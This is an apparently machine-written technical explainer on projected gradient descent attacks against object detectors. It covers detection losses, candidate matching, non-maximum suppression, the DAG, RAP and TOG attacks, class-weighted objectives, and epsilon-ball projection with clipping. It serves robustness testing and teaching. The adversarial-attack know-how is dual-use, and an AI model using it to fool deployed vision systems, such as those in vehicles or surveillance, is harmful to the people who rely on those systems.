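# Projected gradient descent as an attack on object detectors: loss, projection, step size and stopping

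## Object detectors, adversarial examples and the basic attack loop

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds small changes to an input, usually an image, that make a neural network give a wrong answer. The attacker computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers built PGD for image classifiers, which give one label per picture, and mostly use it to measure how much accuracy a network keeps when the images in a test set are attacked.

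Object detection is harder than classification. A classifier categorises a single object in an image, while a detector classifies and locates every object (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). A detector therefore returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually test detectors on two public collections of labelled photographs, PASCAL VOC with 20 classes and COCO with 80.

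### One image through a detector

The early layers of the detector described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) reduce a 1000 by 600 pixel street photograph, showing one car and one pedestrian, to a grid of about 60 by 40 positions. At each position the detector places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 boxes. For each box, the network computes four numbers that shift and resize it, and an objectness score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines objectness as a choice between "object of any class" and background, so this score does not separate cars from pedestrians.

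Most of these candidates are useless, and many of the good ones are near-copies of each other. To remove the near-copies, the detector needs a measure of overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. IoU falls quickly as boxes move apart. If a 100-by-100 box shifts sideways by 50 pixels, it still covers half of its old position, but its IoU with that position is 5,000 / 15,000, or one third.

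Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to delete duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains, until every box has been kept or deleted. In Faster R-CNN, NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 candidates. The 300 with the highest objectness scores go on to the second part of the network, which computes a score for each class and adjusts the box coordinates again.

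Two filters then decide which boxes the user sees. The confidence threshold removes every box that scores below a value the user has picked, say 0.5, and another round of NMS removes the remaining duplicates within each class. Suppose three boxes sit on the car, with scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.35, and one sits on the pedestrian, with a score of 0.75. The threshold removes the 0.35 box, and NMS removes the 0.88 box because it overlaps the 0.92 box almost entirely. That leaves one box on the car and one on the pedestrian. An attacker who lowers only the score of the 0.92 box achieves very little, since NMS then keeps the 0.88 box instead.

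Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and compute classes and coordinates for every candidate in a single pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a recent member of the YOLO family of one-stage detectors, whose dense output holds 8,400 candidates per image. Each candidate has four coordinates and one score per class, with no separate objectness score, so on COCO an attacker can target 84 numbers per candidate.

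Transformer detectors started with DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, 100 on COCO according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction, so DETR needs neither anchors nor NMS. The difference between convolutional and transformer detectors has since started to narrow. By default, YOLO26 now uses a second output that gives at most 300 boxes without NMS, although Jocher and colleagues note that most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS.

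### How researchers score a detector

The usual accuracy measure is average precision (AP), and it behaves in ways that matter a great deal once somebody attacks the detector. Suppose a test set contains four dogs, spread over many images, and the detector returns six dog boxes in total. AP50, the most common version in attack research, counts a box as correct if its IoU with a real dog is at least 0.5 and no higher-scored box has already matched that dog. The scoring program pools the boxes from all the images and ranks them by confidence:

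| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.10 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.02 | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of dogs found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Here each dog adds a quarter of the recall, so AP is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.85. Averaging AP over all classes gives the mean average precision (mAP). COCO's main metric also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes it much lower than AP50. By this measure, the YOLO26 models score 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 on clean images.

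AP is calculated over a whole test set, because it ranks boxes from different images against one another. It also counts boxes that no user would see. The box at rank 6 contributes 0.17 of the 0.85 despite its confidence of 0.02. If an attack divides every score in the table by 50, the order doesn't change and AP stays at 0.85, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports no dogs. Conversely, four false dogs with a confidence of 0.99 would push every correct box four places down the list and cut AP by more than half, even though the detector would still find every dog it found before.

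An ablation by Ren and colleagues gives some idea of how much ranking inside the detector matters too. When the second stage received the 100 candidates with the highest objectness scores, mAP on PASCAL VOC was 55.1%. It fell to 44.6% with 100 candidates picked at random, but was 55.8% with 1,000 random candidates. Scrambling the objectness scores can therefore hurt a two-stage detector, but the damage depends on how many candidates the second stage accepts.

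### Adversarial examples and white-box access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others and offers an explanation that is still useful for intuition. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. Although no value changes by more than ε, the total effect grows with n, which is 1.8 million for a 1000-by-600 colour photograph. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

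An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, point out that a detector can miss an object, give it the wrong class, misplace its box, or report an object that is not there. An adversarial example for a detector is therefore well defined only once the attacker has specified which of these failures count as success.

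PGD is a white-box attack. Winter and colleagues use the term for an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. PGD needs only the gradient, which lists how fast the network's error rises as each pixel value rises. Anyone who can run the network with its parameters can compute the gradient in one backward pass, the operation used in training. Few real attackers have such access, but a developer testing for the worst case does.

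### The loop on a classifier

Write x for the clean image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the attacked image and the clean one. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The attacker wants the δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while no pixel value changes by more than the budget ε. PGD searches for it like this:

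1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run x + δ through the network, compute the loss, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel value by the step size α in that direction.
4. Project: if a pixel value has moved further than ε from its clean value, put it back at the limit.
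5. Go back to step 2, until the loop has used up its T iterations or the attack has succeeded.

In one line, with Π for the projection, the update is

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)) )

A pixel with a clean value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 as long as its gradient is positive. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later turns negative, the pixel drops to 126. Every pixel moves according to the sign of its own gradient, so one with a large gradient moves as far as one with a tiny gradient. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, moving every pixel by the full step is the fastest way to raise the loss, at least while the loss is roughly linear.

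The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss L. Optimisation methods conventionally minimise, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) described the procedure as projected gradient descent on −L, which is the same as projected gradient ascent on L. Training instead holds the images fixed and changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss.

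### Where PGD came from and why it became the standard test

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step predecessor of the projected gradient descent attack. FGSM computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the whole budget ε: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%, though with a large budget, a quarter of the full pixel range.

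A single large step uses only the gradient at the clean image, but the gradient changes as the image moves toward the edge of the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient and clipping the pixels after each one. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the small steps fooled the classifier more often than the single large step for budgets below 48 out of 255. Their method is the loop above without the random start.

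Mądry and colleagues added the argument that made PGD the standard test. A search like this can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss and miss a nearby image with a much higher loss. To check for this, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other such attacks too.

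Their own results show why the one-step test is not good enough. They trained a network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points compared with 20 steps of PGD.

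The conjecture is sometimes overstated, though. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. The accuracy of their MNIST network also fell from 93.2% to 90.4% when they ran the 40-step attack from 20 random starts instead of one, so the starting point matters for some images. All of this evidence comes from small images with a single label each.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every possible perturbation is computationally intractable. Researchers therefore run an attack such as PGD, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The paper also reports that on ImageNet, plain PGD with a fixed step size typically gives a figure within 1% of that from a computationally much heavier combination of attacks. That is a good reason to keep using PGD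 on classifiers, but it doesn't settle whether the same recipe is strong enough on detectors.

### What a detector changes

The attack loop needs only a loss to increase and the gradient of that loss, so it can be run on a detector as well as a classifier. But its usual loss, projection, step size and stopping rule come from attacks on classifiers, and the attacker has to choose them again for a detector.

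The loss differs most obviously, because a classifier has one label to get wrong, whereas a detector has thousands of candidate boxes, with errors in class, position and often objectness that the attacker can combine or attack separately. Detectors also usually resize their input (Faster R-CNN scales the shorter side to 600 pixels), so a perturbation budget that holds at one size may not hold at another. The step size that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, suited small images with a single label, but may not suit a street scene with thirty objects. An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label flips, but a detector has no single label to monitor, and AP can't be used instead because it is computed over the whole test set.

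## What the attack maximises when the output is boxes and scores

PGD maximises a single number, but a detector outputs thousands. Developers also need a single number to adjust the network's parameters during training, so they use the detection loss, which measures how wrong all the candidate boxes are. Attackers usually maximise this loss, one of its terms, or a variation on it.

### The detection loss, term by term

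YOLOv3, a one-stage detector with a separate objectness score, makes a convenient example because its loss has every term an attacker might want. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write out that loss in full. Grouped by what it measures, it has three parts:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_cls

Before calculating any of them, the training code pairs some candidates with true objects. These are the matched candidates, and all the others count as background. Write oᵢ for the objectness score of candidate i, Σₘ for a sum over the matched candidates and Σᵤ for a sum over the unmatched ones. The objectness term is

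L_obj = − Σₘ log(oᵢ) − λ_noobj · Σᵤ log(1 − oᵢ)

A matched candidate with an objectness score of 0.9 adds −log(0.9), or 0.11, to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Unmatched candidates add more to the loss when their scores are higher. The weight λ_noobj controls how much unmatched candidates count, which matters because there are thousands of them and usually only a few matched ones.

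The box term compares the centre (xᵢ, yᵢ), width wᵢ and height hᵢ of each matched candidate with the true values, written in capitals:

L_box = λ_box · Σₘ [ (xᵢ − Xᵢ)² + (yᵢ − Yᵢ)² + (√wᵢ − √Wᵢ)² + (√hᵢ − √Hᵢ)² ]

Because of the square roots, a 10-pixel error in width adds about eight times as much to the loss for an object 20 pixels wide as for one 200 pixels wide.

The class term uses pᵢ(c), the probability that candidate i gives to class c:

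L_cls = − Σₘ [ log pᵢ(correct class) + Σ log(1 − pᵢ(c)) ]

The inner sum runs over all the wrong classes, so a matched candidate adds to the loss if it gives the correct class a low probability or any wrong class a high one.

The loss varies between detectors. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write its general form with only a class term and a box term. A detector with no objectness score indicates background through its class scores, either with an extra background class or with a low score for every class, so its unmatched candidates enter the loss through the class term.

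### How matching decides what the loss covers

YOLOv3's box and class loss terms include only matched candidates, so the matching rule determines which candidates an attack on those terms can target.

When the region proposal network (RPN), the first stage of Faster R-CNN, is trained, an anchor counts as positive if its overlap with a true object exceeds a threshold, so one car can have many positive anchors. SSD, an early one-stage detector used in most of the experiments below, also matches several of its reference boxes to one object. YOLOv3 assigns each true object to a single candidate, chosen by the position of the object's centre and by overlap with the anchors. DETR also pairs each object with one prediction.

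In anchor-based detectors, the match depends only on the anchors and the true boxes. Altering the pixels changes neither, so the same candidates stay matched throughout the attack. In DETR, the match depends on the predictions and can change during the attack. Matches in the second stage of Faster R-CNN can also change, because the RPN proposes different regions for the attacked image than for the clean one.

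### Why the attacker doesn't use the final boxes

PGD can't directly attack the number of boxes the user sees, because the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. The confidence threshold and NMS either keep or discard each box, so raising a pixel value by 1 usually leaves the same boxes on the screen.

The scores of the surviving boxes have a useful gradient, but it contains no information about the boxes that NMS has deleted, which will replace the survivors.

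The training loss avoids both problems. Zhang and Wang, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, point out that developers remove the NMS module for training and attach the losses directly to the network's outputs. The attacker can run the same code, but continue the backward pass to the pixels and keep the parameters fixed. However, the loss is only a proxy, and it can rise a lot while the detector still finds every object.

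### Three candidates on one dog

Suppose three candidate boxes cover the same dog and overlap so much that NMS keeps only one. Their scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the detector shows every box that scores at least 0.3 and survives NMS. On the clean image, it shows only the 0.9 box.

As with the car in the earlier example, lowering only the top box's score, here to 0.05, lets the 0.7 box through NMS. If the attacker lowers that score as well, the 0.4 box gets through. The detector misses the dog only when all three scores are below 0.3, so the loss has to cover all three candidates.

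Covering them all is necessary but not sufficient. Say each candidate adds −log(score) to the loss, which gives 1.38 on the clean image:

| Attack | Scores afterwards | Loss | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.38 | a dog at 0.9 |
| One box pushed far down | 0.05, 0.7, 0.4 | 4.27 | a dog at 0.7 |
| All boxes pushed down a little | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.16 | nothing |

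When the loss is a sum over candidate boxes, an attack that fails to hide an object can have a higher loss than one that succeeds. Extreme errors on a few boxes can raise the sum as much as moderate errors on all of them, but only errors on all of them hide the object.

The gradient makes this slightly worse. A detector computes a raw score for each candidate and then maps it to a value s between 0 and 1. For a loss of −log(s), the gradient with respect to the raw score has magnitude 1 − s, which is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three candidates. The weakest box gets six times the gradient of the strongest, although the strongest is the one displayed. Several of the objectives below differ mainly in how they handle this.

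### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) encountered the replacement problem in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They attacked the proposals that Faster R-CNN generated for the clean image, but the network could produce new proposals for the attacked image and still classify those correctly. They therefore attacked far more proposals, raising the IoU threshold of the NMS step inside the RPN from 0.70 to 0.90 so that it deleted only near-identical boxes. This increased the average number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000. With so many, most plausible boxes lie within a few pixels of one that the attack already targets.

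The method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), keeps the proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. It then gives each proposal n a wrong label. The wrong labels come from a random reshuffling of the classes, which is the same for the whole image, so every dog might become a bus. DAG minimises

L_DAG = Σₙ [ f(correct class) − f(wrong class) ]

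where f is the raw class score of proposal n. Each step lowers the correct class and raises the wrong one, and DAG drops a proposal from the sum as soon as its correct class is no longer the top one. (DAG and the RAP attack below have their own step sizes and stopping rules, which differ from PGD's.)

Because DAG uses raw scores, the loss gradient with respect to the class scores is the same size for every proposal still in the sum, however confident the proposal is. Proposals that are already misclassified contribute nothing. In the dog example, DAG would weight the three boxes equally at first, then concentrate on whichever one was still classified correctly.

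On PASCAL VOC, DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9%. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the same perturbations and added them to the images, mAP was 68.7%. Shuffling didn't change the size of the perturbations, so the damage came from their pattern.

DAG attacks only class scores. Nothing in its objective refers to the position of a box.

### Robust Adversarial Perturbation

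Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the RPN alone. If it proposes no good regions, the second stage has nothing to classify, and the same perturbation might work on other detectors that use a similar RPN. Their objective, which the Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) attack minimises, has a label part and a shape part:

L_RAP = Σⱼ zⱼ · [ log(sⱼ) + (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

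Here sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j, and Δxⱼ, Δyⱼ, Δwⱼ and Δhⱼ are the four corrections that the RPN applies to the anchor. The switch zⱼ is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Minimising log(sⱼ) lowers the objectness score. Minimising the squared terms pushes the corrections towards τ, which Li, Tian and colleagues set to 100,000, so that the box has the wrong position and shape.

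The shape part makes sense because Faster R-CNN picks proposals for its second stage by rank, not absolute score, so a proposal whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.35 may well get through. That proposal is less useful to the detector if its box is badly wrong.

The two parts look oddly unbalanced, though. The label part changes at a rate of at most 0.6 with respect to a raw objectness score, while the shape part changes at a rate of about 200,000 with respect to one correction. As printed, with no weights on either part, the formula makes RAP almost entirely an attack on the boxes.

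Perturbations built for a Faster R-CNN's own region proposal network (RPN) cut its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 59.2% to 5.1% on 3,000 COCO images. Gaussian noise lowered it only to 58.7%.

These figures can't be used to rank DAG and RAP, because the datasets and perturbation limits differ. Zhang and Wang tested both attacks on the same SSD with a perturbation limit of 8. DAG reduced the undefended detector's score from 72.1% to 0.3%, and RAP reduced it to 6.6%. On their most robust detector, which scored 48.0% on clean images, DAG reduced the score to 28.5% and RAP only to 44.9%.

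These comparisons depend heavily on each team's implementation, since SSD has no RPN and each team has to adapt the attacks. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, also ran their own version of DAG on an undefended SSD. It reduced mAP only from 75.2% to 29.1%, and on an SSD with a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features) only from 80.6% to 79.5%. A result labelled "DAG" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the attack was implemented.

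### The four forms of TOG

DAG and RAP aim for any kind of mistake. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, describe a family of attacks called TOG (targeted objectness gradient) that lets the attacker choose the kind. All four forms use PGD's sign step and projection. They differ in the term of the loss, in the reference labels that the loss compares the output with, and in whether the update goes up (+) or down (−) the gradient:

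| Goal | Update before projection | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: any mistake | + α · sign(∇L) | the true objects |
| Vanishing: no objects | − α · sign(∇L_obj) | an empty list |
| Fabrication: many false objects | + α · sign(∇L_obj) | an empty list |
| Mislabelling: chosen wrong classes | − α · sign(∇L) | the true boxes with the wrong labels |

A plus sign moves the output away from the reference labels, and a minus sign towards them. The mislabelling attack uses a minus sign because its reference labels are already false. If the attacker labels the stop sign's box "umbrella" and leaves everything else correct, reducing the loss makes the detector label the stop sign an umbrella and still label the person next to it a person.

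The vanishing and fabrication attacks both compute the loss against an empty list of objects. No candidate then has a match, and the objectness term becomes −Σ log(1 − oᵢ) over all candidates. The vanishing attack reduces this term, which pushes every objectness score towards 0, and the fabrication attack increases it, which pushes every score towards 1. It doesn't matter which of the dog's three candidates the matching rule has picked, because all of them have the same target.

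The pull on each raw score also changes. For −log(1 − o) its strength is o, so candidates with objectness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 get pulls of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The vanishing attack therefore pulls hardest on the most confident box, the reverse of the −log(s) loss in the dog example. This should suit a detector with NMS, which also starts from the highest score.

The untargeted form has a weakness in detectors that match one candidate per object. Suppose YOLOv3 matches the dog to the 0.9 candidate and treats the other two as background. Maximising the whole loss then lowers the score of the 0.9 box and raises the scores of the other two, which also fit the dog well. Many detectors leave unmatched candidates that strongly overlap an object out of the background sum, so the attack neither raises nor lowers their scores.

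The earlier *TOG* report by Chow and colleagues defines some of the attacks differently, which can confuse readers comparing results. It uses the whole loss for the vanishing attack, but this makes no difference on YOLOv3 because the box and class terms are zero when no candidate has a match. For fabrication, it increases the whole loss with the detector's own output on the clean image as the reference, which is nearly the same update as the later paper's untargeted attack. This update can plausibly serve both attacks because thousands of background candidates feed the objectness term, so increasing the whole loss tends to fill the image with false boxes.

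The four goals produce results that look very different to a user but have almost the same mAP. In the earlier report, a YOLOv3 with 83.4% mAP on PASCAL VOC fell to 0.3% under the vanishing attack, which removes detections, and to 1.4% under fabrication, which fills the image with false ones, with 10 steps and a budget of about 8. Mislabelling reduced mAP to 1.7% when the target was the least likely class and to 4.6% when it was the second most likely.

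Mislabelling attacks also need a detected object to relabel. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, note that DAG and TOG's mislabelling attack can't make a detector report a cat in an image where it detects no objects. TOG's fabrication attack does create objects, but doesn't let the attacker choose their class. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead take a second image that contains a cat and record the activations of an internal layer of the detector. Their attack minimises the weighted squared distance between those activations and the attacked image's, rather than using a loss on the detector's output. The weights favour the channels and positions that matter most for the cat. The attack still uses PGD, with a sign step and a limit on how much each pixel can change.

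### Giving every class a fair share

A street photograph might have 18 matched candidates on cars and 2 on a dog. If the loss averages over all 20, the dog has a tenth of the weight, and PGD can raise the loss a lot by attacking only the cars. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on the total loss did leave some objects in an image intact. They identified two causes, a single object whose loss grows without limit and a single class with far more candidates than the others.

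Their class-weighted loss tackles both. It caps the class loss and the box loss of each candidate at 6, averages within each class, and then averages over the classes in the image:

L_CW = (1/C) · Σ_c (1/n_c) · Σⱼ [ min(ℓ_cls, 6) + min(ℓ_box, 6) ]

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of matched candidates of class c, and j runs over those candidates. In the street photograph, the dog's share of the weight rises from 10% to 50%. Once a candidate gives the correct class a probability below about 0.25%, its class loss reaches the cap of 6 and its gradient becomes zero, so the remaining steps target other candidates.

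Chen and colleagues trained an SSD on attacked images and then attacked it in several ways with a budget of 8. The comparison separates the effects of the ingredients rather well:

| Attack on the trained SSD (PASCAL VOC) | mAP |
|---|---|
| Class loss only | 22.4% |
| Class and box losses, capped, no class balancing | 22.4% |
| Class and box losses, capped, with class balancing | 19.9% |

Adding the box loss and the cap did not strengthen the attack, but balancing the classes improved it by 2.5 points. On COCO, where images usually contain more classes, the full class-weighted attack beat the class loss alone by more, with 9.2% against 14.2% on a detector trained in the same way. Balancing can also weaken the attack on individual classes. On the undefended SSD, the class-weighted attack left cars with an AP of 9.2%, while the version without class balancing left 1.0%.

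### Is it best to attack every term at once?

One reason to attack class, position and existence together is that a detector can fail on any of them, so the attack has more ways to succeed. Chen and colleagues add that an attack using only one loss term may not damage the detector's other branch.

Zhang and Wang tested that last point in 2019 on a standard SSD. They made one-step attacks with a budget of 8, some from the class loss and some from the box loss, and measured label and box accuracy on candidates whose reference boxes overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.5. Both types of attack made the labels and the boxes less accurate.

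They offer two explanations. The class and box branches share most of the network, so a perturbation that corrupts the shared features degrades both. NMS also uses both scores and positions, so errors in the scores affect which positions survive, and vice versa. Since they measured this result before NMS, only the shared network can explain it.

An attack on one loss term therefore also affects the other branch. Zhang and Wang also found a reason why combining terms can backfire. They plotted the class gradient against the box gradient at each pixel, and the two differed in size and often pointed in different directions. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so where the two have opposite signs, the larger one sets the direction of the step. If the class gradient at a pixel is +0.5 and the box gradient is −2, the sum is −1.5, and the step moves the pixel in the direction that makes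 the classification slightly better. Part of the perturbation in a combined attack therefore works against one of the terms, and how much depends on their arbitrary scales.

Testing on undefended detectors doesn't show which loss makes the stronger attack, because every attack reduces their accuracy to nearly zero. On the undefended SSD, Zhang and Wang's class-loss attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% and their box-loss attack to 0.0%. They also trained four robust versions of the same detector, using different losses to generate the training images. The class-loss attack was stronger on all four, by 3 to 10 points.

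Li, Chen and Hu ran a broader comparison, with 20 steps of PGD on detectors that had all gone through adversarial training. They tried a classification-loss attack, a localisation-loss attack (box coordinates only) and a class-weighted sum of both. These are the AP50 scores:

| Detector and dataset | Budget | Clean images | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Class-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
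| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 8 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| SSD, PASCAL VOC | 8 | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 4 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| FCOS (one-stage), COCO | 4 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| DN-DETR (transformer), COCO | 4 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |

The localisation-loss attack is by far the weakest in every case. It lowers the adversarially trained DN-DETR's result by barely one point, although it took an undefended DN-DETR from 61.9 to 6.4. Adversarial training seems to greatly reduce the damage that spreads from the box loss to the class scores. Testing with this loss alone would badly overestimate robustness.

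The other two attacks are closer in strength. On Faster R-CNN, attacking the classification loss is better by about 3 points on both datasets, while on the other three detectors, attacking the class-weighted sum is better by about 1 point or less. Neither is always better. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the two changes in the combined attack, which adds the box term and reweights the classes. Chen and colleagues' results on SSD suggest that most of the benefit comes from the reweighting.

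Part of the reason for the weak localisation attack is probably the yardstick. A box has to slide sideways by a third of its width before AP50 stops counting it as correct. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, a slide of about 14% is enough. Li, Chen and Hu also report results at 0.75 for a more robust Faster R-CNN on COCO, and there the order changes:

| Attack on the more robust Faster R-CNN | AP50 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
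|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 31.6 |
| Classification loss | 25.5 | 15.1 |
| Localisation loss | 40.5 | 17.0 |
| Class-weighted sum | 29.3 | 14.0 |

The localisation loss goes from a distant third to nearly matching the classification loss, and the class-weighted sum becomes the strongest attack. The best loss depends on the detector and on how accurate the boxes must be to count. For AP50, the classification loss is a good default. A tester who cares about tight boxes or is working with an unfamiliar detector should also run the class-weighted sum and report the lower score.

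## The epsilon-ball and the projection step

Without the budget ε, PGD could turn a photograph into noise, and it would be no surprise if a detector found nothing in it. The epsilon-ball is the set of images within ε of the clean image, and the projection moves any image outside this set to the nearest point inside it.

### Two balls and their projections

The shape of the ball depends on how the attacker measures distance. Attacks on whole images mostly use the L∞ norm and sometimes the L2 norm. For a perturbation δ with one entry δᵢ for every pixel value (three per pixel in a colour image), these are

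‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ δᵢ² )

The L∞ ball with ε = 8 contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the clean one by more than 8, however many values change. The L2 ball limits the combined size of all the changes, so a few values can change a lot if the rest barely move. Each ball has a simple projection:

L∞: Π(δ)ᵢ = max(−ε, min(δᵢ, ε))

L2: Π(δ) = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

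Suppose a perturbation has only two values, (3, 4), and the budget is 2.5. Clipping gives (2.5, 2.5), which points in a different direction. The L2 norm of (3, 4) is 5, so scaling halves it to (1.5, 2) and keeps its direction.

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) defines the projection as the allowed point with the smallest Euclidean distance from the proposed one, and gives clipping as the exact solution for L∞. For a proposed point δ, the projection is the allowed z that minimises Σ (zᵢ − δᵢ)². Each zᵢ is limited to [−ε, ε] independently of the others and appears in only one term, so each term can be minimised separately. If δᵢ is within the limits, zᵢ = δᵢ makes its term zero. If δᵢ is above ε, the closest allowed value is zᵢ = ε, and if it is below −ε, the closest is zᵢ = −ε.

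For L2, the triangle inequality shows that scaling δ down to length ε is a correct projection when ‖δ‖₂ > ε. Any z in the ball satisfies ‖δ − z‖₂ ≥ ‖δ‖₂ − ‖z‖₂ ≥ ‖δ‖₂ − ε. The scaled point is on the line from zero to δ, exactly ‖δ‖₂ − ε from δ, so no point in the ball is closer.

### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 255

The attacked image also has to be an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 255. Zhang and Wang therefore define the allowed set as the part of the L∞ ball that lies inside this range. For a clean value x, the two constraints merge into one interval for the perturbation:

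lower limit = max(−ε, −x), upper limit = min(ε, 255 − x)

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) combines a cap on each value with the image range in the same way. Each value still has its own interval, so by the proof above, clipping to the merged interval gives the nearest allowed image.

Suppose ε = 8. A pixel value that starts at 100 may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. One that starts at 250 may lie anywhere from 242 to 255, because pixel values cannot exceed 255.

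| Step | From 100: proposed | From 100: after projection | From 250: proposed | From 250: after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 252 | 252 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 | 254 | 254 |
| 3 | 106 | 106 | 256 | 255 |
| 4 | 108 | 108 | 257 | 255 |
| 5 | 110 | 108 | 257 | 255 |

The bright value stops after three steps with a change of 5, and the darker one stops after four with a change of 8. Neither moves again unless its gradient changes sign, in which case the bright value could fall as far as 242. In an overexposed sky, the attacker can therefore darken pixels by the full epsilon but can hardly brighten them.

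Many programs clip twice, first to ±ε and then to the image range. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that for L∞ this gives the same result, in either order, as clipping once to the overlap of the two intervals. For L2, scaling the perturbation to the budget and then clipping to the image range always gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one. Suppose the clean values are 250 and 100, the L2 budget is 10, and the proposed perturbation is (12, 9), with a norm of 15. Scaling gives (8, 6), and clipping the first value at 255 gives (5, 6), with a norm of about 7.8. The nearest allowed point is (5, 8.7), which uses the full budget. The two-step method leaves about a fifth of the budget unused, so the attack is slightly weaker than the stated ε suggests. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes the same problem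 in tests with random noise, and offers an algorithm that finds the scale at which the noise has the right norm after clipping.

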